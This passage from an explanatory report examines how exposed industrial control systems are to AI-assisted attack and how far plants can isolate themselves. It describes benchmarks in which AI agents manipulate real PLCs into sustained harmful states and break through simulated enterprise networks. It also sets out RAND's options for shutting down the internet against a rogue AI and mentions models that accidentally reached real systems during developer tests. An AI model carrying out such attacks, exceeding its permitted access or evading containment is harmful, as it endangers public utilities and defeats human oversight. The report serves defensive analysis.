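The air gap also kept the attackers from reliably controlling the malware inside the plant, so they had to program most of its decisions in advance. An AI agent depends on trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, but from outside an air gap it would see no results unless somebody smuggled a working model in. AI may well make the programming less work than it was in 2010, but an attacker would still have to learn how the plant works and get the malware across the air gap.

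Stuxnet shows that an attacker with a government's budget and patience can get past an air gap. It is weak evidence about how well an air gap would stop the attackers a small water company is more likely to face, such as criminals who target whatever systems they find exposed.

### Disconnecting in an emergency

A plant that is normally connected can still disconnect when something goes wrong. The best-known example of recovery by hand is from Ukraine, where intruders opened breakers at three regional electricity companies on December 23, 2015, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres took much longer to recover because the intruders had also wrecked devices that relayed commands to the substations. More than two months later, staff were still working some of the breakers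 manually.

The Ukrainian companies were lucky that their substations still had manual switches and that staff knew how to use them, but they switched to manual only after the damage. In Denmark, some operators disconnected before similar damage occurred. SektorCERT, which monitors the networks of Danish utilities, reported that attackers broke into 22 energy companies in May 2023, mainly through flaws in their firewalls. Several companies cut their internet connections and ran in what the Danes call island mode, and the attacks didn't interrupt customers' supply. The firewalls had been the barrier between these companies and the internet, so the companies had little choice but to disconnect.

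American policy has begun to include this kind of planning, for instance in CISA's CI Fortify programme. Cleveland (2026) argues in *Why Protecting Critical Infrastructure Security Requires a Military Mindset* that operators should look beyond the intrusion itself and make contingency plans for disruption, as an army would.

Such plans need to include any AI system that the plant uses. CISA and its partners recommend a fallback from AI to traditional automation or manual control. Suppose a cloud service has lowered the tank's set point to 30% for the afternoon because electricity will be cheaper at night. If the company cuts the link at four o'clock and the PLC keeps the last value it received, the town will start the evening with its tank less than a third full. The PLC should automatically return the set point to 60% when it loses contact with the service.

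### How long can people run a plant by hand?

The published figures mostly concern manual operation, which is different from isolation. When the water company cuts its outside links, the PLC still runs the tank automatically. Staff have to work the valves by hand only if the PLC has failed or they no longer trust it, for instance because an intruder may have rewritten its program. A plant that could run isolated for a month might run for only a day by hand.

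Hinton reports that in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security professionals, only 15% said their sites could run by hand for more than 48 hours, and another 40% didn't know. Executives are more confident. In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) draws the same contrast.

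These are the opinions of security staff, who wouldn't usually operate the valves themselves, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The true share could be higher or lower than 15%, but the 40% is still informative, because a site that had recently practised for two days would presumably know the answer. According to an earlier SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations in 2023 had documented and exercised a plan for running engineering systems in a reduced or manual way during an attack. But an exercise may last only an afternoon, and "reduced" can mean that most of the plant is idle.

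Forty-eight hours is often too short for a full recovery. In the previous SANS survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), removing an intruder and restoring normal operation after containing an incident took two days or more in about 55% of cases and over a month in 19%. Not all of those plants had to run by hand in the meantime, but at those that did, few staff could have kept going until normal operation resumed. Only a third of organisations in that survey test or simulate their recovery procedures for industrial equipment.

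The simplest reason critical systems are hard to disconnect is the labour needed to run them on site. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed day and night takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A water company that had to keep one person at each of a dozen pumping stations would need around sixty people, and a small utility may have ten. It could cover a weekend by borrowing people, cancelling leave and asking for overtime, but this would get steadily harder afterwards.

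CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This loss won't appear in any budget, but it makes isolation harder over time. A company that adopts AI in 2026 still has operators who remember the old procedures. In ten years many of them will have retired, and the fallback plan may depend on skills that nobody on the shift has.

### Shutting down the internet instead

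If a dangerous AI system were spreading from computer to computer, a government might consider cutting off the internet and leaving the plants as they are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to try to shut the internet down.

Vermeer's first option is to disrupt routing, the process by which networks exchange information about where to send traffic. If all the largest network providers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up other routes through smaller networks.

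Another option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as a company's web address into numerical addresses. This looks easier to arrange, because nine of the twelve organisations that operate the root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, since software needs names much less than people do.

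The remaining option is for governments to physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the places where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,500 exchange points by one count, and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

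Vermeer concludes that none of these methods would reliably work, and that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI system without removing it. A shutdown would also do great harm, because industrial control, finance, traffic control and public safety all depend on the internet. People would have to fight the AI system without their usual means of coordinating. The decision to shut down would also be hard to make quickly. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents found that they first needed to establish who or what was behind it.

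The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, but calls them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. Unlike a global shutdown, an operator can isolate a plant without anyone else's agreement, and the rest of society stays online. Local isolation would also make a wider shutdown less harmful, since a water plant that can already run offline wouldn't fail along with the network.

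### Which systems can bear it?

Large staffed plants with dangerous processes are the best candidates for permanent isolation, or at least for a one-way gateway. Power stations, refineries and chemical works have people on site around the clock who can make changes locally. Isolation takes more staff time, slows repairs and rules out remote help from suppliers, but the protection is usually worth these drawbacks because of what an intruder could do at such a site.

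Small unstaffed sites are technically the easiest to isolate, but often the most awkward to run in isolation. The hilltop tank can run from week to week without outside information, but the company needs to know if the pump fails. A device that can send alarms but can't receive commands would alert the company and cost much less than a daily visit. Someone would then have to go to the site to change the set point, perhaps a few times a year. Many of the exposed sites on mobile networks could probably work like this, and it seems odd that more don't.

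Power grids and long pipelines can't run without some form of communication, because a change in one place affects equipment hundreds of kilometres away. Generators adjust to small imbalances automatically, so a grid wouldn't collapse the moment its links failed, but operators need readings from the whole region to prevent overloaded lines. They can avoid the public internet by owning or leasing separate links, but this is expensive, and office computers connected to both networks remain a weak point. With only telephones and crews at the substations, operators might manage for hours or days, but they would have to run the system more cautiously and perhaps cut off some customers.

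Systems that take their settings from a cloud service can stay isolated only as long as their local fallback is adequate. An office building's heating may run this way for months, though with higher bills. A factory whose production schedule comes from a server abroad may be able to run only until the end of the shift.

Most other plants should be able to tolerate a few days of isolation if they have prepared for it. Over weeks, smaller dependencies begin to matter. Some software stops working when it can't confirm its licence with the maker, digital certificates expire, clocks drift apart, and staff have to order chlorine by telephone. Few of these problems appear on a network diagram. A company could find many of them by disconnecting its outside links for a planned weekend, with extra staff on duty and ready to reconnect them quickly.

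## Can AI break in through the connections that remain?

Most plants will keep some of their connections. Suppose the water company has taken its PLC off the public internet and put a buffer zone between the office and the plant, but has kept a login for the pump supplier. An intruder would have to break into the office or the supplier, get from there to a machine that can connect to the plant through the firewall, and then work out how to make an unfamiliar PLC overfill the tank. They would need ordinary hacking skills to break into the office and some knowledge of industrial control to overfill the tank. Few people have both, which has probably protected many poorly defended plants.

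AI agents would remove that protection if they could supply whichever skills an attacker lacks. Researchers have mostly tested this on separate parts of an attack. Some experiments start inside the plant, next to the PLC, and others cover only the office network.

### Harming a simulated plant through a real PLC

The most detailed test of the final step is *PLCBench*, which researchers in China and Britain released in August 2026. They connected real commercial PLCs to simulated processes. Ten times a second, a computer sent each PLC the readings its sensors would have produced, collected the PLC's commands and worked out how the process would respond. This made the PLC behave as it would in a plant, without putting any plant equipment at risk.

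The researchers used four PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, and ran the same four processes on each. The processes were a single tank much like the water company's, a heater, a vessel in which the operator has to manage level and temperature together, and a set of four linked tanks. For each process, the agent had to maintain a harmful state for 30 seconds without a break. In the single tank, it had to keep the level above 85%. The linked tanks were harder, because the agent had to keep one above 85% and another between 45% and 60%.

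The test covered five AI models: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 attempts. An attempt ended when the agent stopped, or after 100 actions or an hour, whichever came first.

Every agent began with network access to the PLC, the PLC's address, a description of the process, the harmful goal and a limited view of the process readings. It did not know which protocol the PLC used, what program it was running or which of its stored values affected the process. It had to find these out with public software, by sending the PLC messages and watching what happened. The results therefore don't measure how hard it is to reach a PLC in the first place, which is trivial at a hilltop tank with an open modem but may be most of the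 work at a plant behind two firewalls.

Two precautions make the results easier to trust. Before testing any agent, the researchers ran each process for an hour without interference to check that it stayed stable, then ran a script that already had the answers to check that the harmful state was possible. They also scored each attempt from network records and the simulation's log, so an agent could not raise its score by wrongly reporting success.

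| Stage | Attempts that reached it, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's industrial service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Overall, 31.3% of attempts succeeded. Of the failures, 98 happened before the agent could read any data, 62 after it had changed a relevant value, and only five in between. An agent that could read from these PLCs could nearly always write to them, because the researchers had deliberately left them writable. Many real PLCs restrict writing no more than these did, but the figures probably overstate the danger to PLCs whose owners have locked them down.

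Changing a relevant value often wasn't enough because the control loop counteracts such changes. If someone briefly forces the tank's inlet valve open, the PLC detects that the level has risen above the set point and shuts the valve again. The agent had to find a change that the loop wouldn't undo, and for the linked tanks it had to balance several changes at once. Of the 33 attempts that changed a relevant value in the linked tanks, 11 succeeded. The PLCs' built-in protection didn't rule out the harmful states, some of which began below the level that triggered it.

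Success rates also varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, or 79%. Gemini 3.5 Flash came next with 15 successes, followed by Kimi K2.7 with 9, Sonnet 5 with 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 5. The researchers counted an explicit refusal as a failure, so refusals could partly explain a low score.

GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with all 16 combinations of PLC and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of them. An attacker can keep trying until something works if nobody is watching the network. Reliability matters much more at a plant where the staff would notice the first failure and cut the connection.

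### Friction and barriers

The choice of PLC made a big difference to whether an agent could read any data.

| PLC maker | Found the service, of 60 attempts | Read data, of 60 attempts | GPT 5.5 sustained the harm, of 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Schneider | 59 | 58 | 11 |
| Beckhoff | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs in the middle columns use unusual protocols. The researchers call such protocols "friction", meaning that they slow an attacker down but don't reliably stop one. The agents that failed didn't know how to communicate with the PLC, but an agent can learn this by experimenting. GPT 5.5 read data in 9 of its 12 attempts on the Beckhoff PLC and 7 of 12 on the Mitsubishi. A password is different because an agent can understand the protocol perfectly and still not have the password.

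A further experiment supports this view. The researchers ran the same processes on a software PLC that used only Modbus, an easy protocol. All 60 attempts changed a value that the process uses, compared with 57% of attempts on the real PLCs. But only half of the 60 went on to sustain the harmful state, close to the 55% among real-PLC attempts that had changed such a value. The easy protocol helped the agents change relevant values but made little difference to whether they could then sustain the harmful state.

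Each protocol in the main experiment ran on only one PLC, so the results can't show whether the protocol itself or something else about the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi devices caused the trouble. This hardly matters for the friction argument, since GPT 5.5 overcame the trouble in most of its attempts.

Friction still helps defenders somewhat, because staff can notice an intruder's many failed requests. On the Beckhoff PLC, 48 attempts found the service but never read any data, and 40 of those used all 100 actions. The researchers therefore suggest monitoring failed connections, although they didn't test whether this works.

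They also tested how much operating data helps. For three of the processes on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, they repeated 90 attempts with a fuller view of the process, including intermediate measurements and a summary of recent changes. Among attempts that changed a relevant value, the share that went on to sustain the harm rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) with the original view to 64.0% (57 of 89) with the fuller one. Every agent could read from the PLC with either view, so the extra data seems to have helped them control the process.

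This measures how much stolen operating data could help an attacker, a risk that CISA and its partners have warned about. PLCBench recommends letting staff see the detailed readings they need without automatically allowing the same accounts to change anything.

The experiment left out much of what happens at a real plant. Nobody was on duty to see an alarm and intervene, and each agent faced one PLC, while a plant may have hundreds. The researchers did not test any of the defences they propose. On the other hand, GPT 5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so 31.3% is a poor guide to what the strongest agents could do by the end of 2026.

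### Substations and a model water plant

Power grids use different equipment and protocols from a water tank, so an AI that succeeds with one may fail with the other. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks based on digital substations, where networked devices protect and switch high-voltage equipment. The models had to read configuration files in 30 tasks, analyse recorded network traffic in another 30, and act on a simulated device in the other 21, for example by opening a circuit breaker.

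With general-purpose software, the models were good at reading the configuration files but worse at interacting with the simulated device. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on the files and 60% on the device. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 81% on the files and 26% on the device. When the models were given specialised tools that turn substation protocols into simple commands, their scores on the device rose to 98% for GPT-5.1 and 82% for Qwen3.5.

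The downloadable model with the tools therefore outperformed the stronger model without them. Once someone has written such tools, other people can use them without understanding the protocols. This is more evidence that unfamiliar equipment slows attackers down. It also means that a model's test score depends partly on how much help the testers gave it.

Keppler and colleagues also report that the models often failed at the most harmful tasks, such as disabling a protective device. That fits the runs without specialised tools better than it fits a score of 98%. The targets were software imitations of substation devices with no electrical network behind them, so opening a breaker only changed a record in a program.

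Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes cyberattacks re-enacted on a more complete plant, a detailed model of a water treatment facility. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to re-enact them in the summer of 2025. Defenders re-enact attacks to find weak points, then repeat the same attack after making a change to see if it helped. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours with Claude instead of several weeks.

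The researchers had already built many of the tools the attack needed. When one failed during a run, Claude switched to another known method of doing the same thing. The experiment shows that AI can save experts a lot of time, which helps attackers as well as defenders. It is weaker evidence about what a novice could do, because experts set up the whole exercise and Anthropic gives no success rate. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its model is useful for defence. Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date when Anthropic described the work.

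### Getting through the office network

An intruder who starts on the internet usually has to get through ordinary office computers first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete, while another, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system.

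Models improved quickly on both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In March 2026, Folkerts and colleagues at AISI reported in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* that no model had completed more than three of Cooling Tower's seven steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5, the best model in PLCBench, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

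AISI's next range, Zero Energy, addresses the possible objection that somebody had put a weakness in the earlier ranges for the models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network with no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security agencies recommend.

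OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. The models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

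AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating only to models that meet at least one of two conditions. One is the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

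The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to public users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. It is hard to know how much the head start mattered, but the lack of a security team seems more important. A company with staff on watch overnight would have many chances to notice a run that lasted 15.4 hours.

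*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI, however, saw the same model succeed against a hardened network every time. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Irregular may have built tougher targets.

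Irregular's separate scores may be more useful. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evasion. If that pattern holds, new models are getting better at breaking in much faster than at staying hidden, and a network with people watching it would be a much harder target than Zero Energy.

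Zero Energy also stops short of the plant. An enterprise network belongs to Levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on valves and breakers. PLCBench covers the plant end of the route. Even together, the two results don't show that an agent can go all the way from the internet to a damaged plant for a few hundred dollars, and nobody has shown this in a single test of a well-defended site. The agent would still have to cross from the office network to the plant, and a one-way gateway on the only network link would stop it there, whatever it could do on either side.

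### Tests by companies that sell defences

Some of the most alarming results come from companies that stand to benefit from them. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to governments and infrastructure operators, tested AI models in eight industrial scenarios in its laboratory, and they met every objective. The test deserves attention because the agents moved equipment and worked with OT systems that were new to them. But Booz Allen designed the scenarios and could make them easy or hard, and a perfect score shows little about the agents' limits. PLCBench is more informative, partly because many of its attempts failed.

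Frenos, another industrial security company, tested only whether AI models could plan an attack. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Sabin (2026) reports that ten models received information about a target and had to put together the steps of an attack on it. Three of the models produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one reached 5.2%.

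These numbers are hard to interpret. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test or work out why some frontier models did worse than a free one. A reasonable plan can also fall far short of physical harm. In PLCBench, 62 attempts changed the right value and still failed. A written plan could leave out how the control loop would respond.

Frenos's co-founder, Harry Thomas, said that a more capable setup could have improved the scores. Frenos sells defences, so it has an interest in saying this, but CritBench also found that scores improved when its researchers added specialised tools. Sabin also raises a risk that most of the laboratory tests miss. An agent that fails to take control of a plant may still disrupt it, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic.

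### What attackers have done so far

Attackers are already using AI against industrial equipment. The August 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA describes intruders who used AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens PLCs and disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools. The intruders exploited known flaws and owners' failure to set passwords. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory, settings and program.

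The agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools. They believe the attackers were studying their targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. In some cases the attackers wrote to PLCs, which is already a serious intrusion. But the advisory reports no physical damage, and it lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possibilities.

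An intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, got less far. Dragos reported that the intruder used commercial AI models during the break-in, and that the AI identified a possible way from the office network towards the control equipment. An ordinary login stopped the attempt. Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control equipment, and no physical damage followed. Still, the AI seems to have supplied some of the industrial knowledge that a general hacker would lack.

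On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning concerned breaches and stolen data, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The affected sectors included government and law enforcement, so "critical infrastructure" here does not necessarily mean power stations. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to numerous attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations.

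ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that the warning is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a company's defences, which attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. The tool automates the work from studying a target to stealing its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise the attack. The FBI named no victims, gave no number of incidents and reported no physical damage.

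None of these three warnings describes a plant that AI-assisted attackers physically damaged. One possible reason is that attackers can make money more easily by stealing data than by damaging a plant. Those preparing for a future conflict may also be waiting, and causing physical damage may still be difficult for the people and models involved. The record is probably incomplete, because an operator investigating a broken pump may never find out whether an attacker broke it, let alone whether the attacker used AI.

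The evidence is also changing quickly. In September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Earlier in November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years.

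### Would good practice be enough?

The best counterargument is that AI-assisted attackers mostly exploit weaknesses that should have been fixed years ago. The NCSC said in November 2026 that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers only abilities they would typically have had anyway. The attacks were just faster, cheaper and more persistent. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made the same argument in a speech three weeks earlier, blaming weaknesses that organisations had tolerated "for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

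Most of the field evidence supports this. The attackers in the Siemens advisory relied on known flaws and missing passwords. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during their developers' tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. PLCBench's agents succeeded against PLCs that accepted changes from anyone. Removing the hilltop tank's public connection and setting a password would probably stop nearly every attacker who has tried this kind of attack so far.

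But the NCSC was describing attacks it had seen, which came largely from people using cheap open models and ready-made tools. They had no reason to attack a well-defended company when so many others were easier targets. So the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if someone used one of the strongest models to attack a company that had followed the advice.

Zero Energy is the closest thing to a test of that. The network followed many recommended practices and the NCSC had reviewed its design, but GPT-6.2 Astra still got through in all 12 attempts. The agency seems to have taken the result seriously. On December 1, a week after its reassuring message about familiar weaknesses, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their resilience straight away.

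This doesn't refute the reply, because good practice includes more than building a secure network. New Zealand's equivalent agency, also called the NCSC, tells organisations to assume that intruders will get in, monitor their networks for suspicious behaviour, have a response plan, and reduce the number of OT systems reachable from the internet. Zero Energy had the secure design but no monitoring or response. It shows that careful design alone no longer keeps out the strongest models. It is still unknown whether a competent security team would have caught them, and repeating the test with defenders on duty would be more useful than testing an even harder network that nobody is monitoring.

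AISI tested the strongest models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary criminal with a public account wouldn't get the same help. If open-weight models reach the same level, criminals will be able to get that help. Operators therefore have some time to improve their defences, though perhaps not much.

Many utilities will struggle to use AI for defence. Small ones are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading control equipment can interrupt service. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is especially true of industrial equipment. An attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake and has to start again, but a water company's defensive agent could leave a town without water if it blocks the wrong message.

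A large power company can probably afford to have people watch its network overnight, and the low evasion scores suggest that this would be worth the money. A utility with ten employees can't afford that, so its alarms may go to someone who is asleep at home, and an agent that needs 15 hours has a good chance of finishing before anyone looks at the logs. That utility is likely to benefit more from closing a connection it doesn't need than from buying a monitoring system whose alerts nobody has time to read.

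## Where has AI already been given control of equipment?

A utility that has closed every unnecessary connection may still have a purchased AI system on its control network, with its own login and permission to send commands through the firewall. AI systems with this kind of access have controlled cooling in Google data centres since at least 2018 and part of the process at a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. But companies that say "AI runs the plant" may mean anything from a maintenance forecast to a model that moves the valves, and their announcements don't always make clear which.

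### Prediction, advice and control

An AI system for the water company's tank could forecast a pump failure for a planner, recommend a set point to an operator, or send the set point directly to the PLC. Only the last is closed-loop control. The same model could do all three, so the risk depends a lot on where its output goes.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies lists examples of AI at each level of the Purdue model, some established and some only potential. The table groups the main ones by use.

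| Use | Who or what acts on the output | Usual Purdue level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A maintenance planner, or an operator who sees an alarm | 2 and 3 | Detecting early signs of a failing pump |
| Advice | An operator who can refuse | 3 | Recommending a set point |
| Closed-loop control | The equipment | 1, or 2 acting through 1 | Balancing the load between machines |

The AI at Levels 0 to 3 is typically a predictive model trained on plant data. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, typically work at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Speed is one reason. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, points out that LLM agents are slow between commands because reasoning takes time and the internet adds delays. A model that takes several seconds to answer can't replace a PLC that has to respond in milliseconds, but it is fast enough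 to choose a set point once an hour.

### Two valves on a distillation tower

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, gave an AI system control of two valves on a distillation tower at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The tower purifies butadiene, one of the main ingredients of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic controllers hadn't fully solved this problem.

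The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. Trial and error on a working chemical plant would be dangerous, so ENEOS and its supplier, the automation company Yokogawa, built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on that. Engineers then checked its behaviour and returned it to training if they couldn't explain what it did or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The companies then let the AI move the valves directly.

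The AI then worked within fixed, rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stayed on, and operators could stop the AI and go back to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the model "was never the only safety barrier".

In early 2022, the AI controlled the tower for 35 days without anyone taking over manually, and all the product met its specification. Over the following year, it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had agreed to adopt the AI officially, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

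Yokogawa sponsored the article, and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's own conference, where a customer would be unlikely to dwell on failures. The 40% figure compares the AI with people adjusting valves by hand, not with the best possible conventional controller. Still, ENEOS would hardly have kept the system for four years if it regularly spoiled the product.

This is good evidence that AI can control a narrow task directly and reliably. It is much weaker evidence about LLMs, or about AI that controls a whole plant. The ENEOS system takes in plant data and outputs settings for two valves. It can't read text such as emails, and its errors can do only as much harm as those two valves allow.

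### Data centres, control rooms and grids

From 2016, an AI model recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centres, who found that applying them by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its replacement, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the data centre. It could choose only settings that met the operators' safety constraints, and a local control system checked the choice again before acting on it. Operators could take back control from the AI at any time. Energy savings averaged around 30%.

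The operators themselves wanted the savings without the manual work. Other companies will probably feel the same pressure, because paying someone to enter an AI's recommendations by hand looks like a waste of money when those recommendations are nearly always right.

*深度智控* (2026), a profile in the newspaper 经济参考报, describes a Chinese company of the same name that sold a similar service to an internet firm. The company's founder, Li Hui, said the customer had wanted at least 10% more efficiency than its existing AI system provided. His team went from receiving the data to optimised control in 17 days, and efficiency rose by 22% to 28%. These figures come from Li, and the customer later invested in the company. The profile doesn't mention any limits on what the AI could change. Seventeen days is also very short compared with the six months of advice at ENEOS, although mistakes are less dangerous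 in cooling servers than in distilling a flammable gas.

Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, has the broader aim of running control rooms autonomously. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live trial at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. AI agents make recommendations and take some decisions automatically to correct abnormal conditions before they become serious. Borouge's chief operating officer called this the petrochemical industry's first autonomous operation by AI. ENEOS had been running its tower with AI for four years by then, so the two companies presumably mean different things by "autonomous".

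The trial is harder to judge than the tower because the announcement reports only a "potential" increase in efficiency, not a measured one. Honeywell also expects the agents to help less experienced operators run plants as older staff retire. That would solve a real problem, but those operators would be the least prepared to take over if the agents failed.

Recent American work on power grids seems to use AI more to advise operators than to control equipment. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Some other automation projects may not involve AI control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) covers a test in which engineers adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically. Conventional controllers can do this too,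 so the test isn't evidence that AI has run a reactor.

### Robots run by general-purpose models

The systems at ENEOS and Google each learned one job. General-purpose models, which also write code and answer questions, can now operate robots, and they improved quickly in autumn 2026.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor in every attempt at that task. But all the models together got only five dishes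 into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a pair of real robot arms, running each task 30 times. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in these tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks two general-purpose models above every system designed specifically for robots, but it also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

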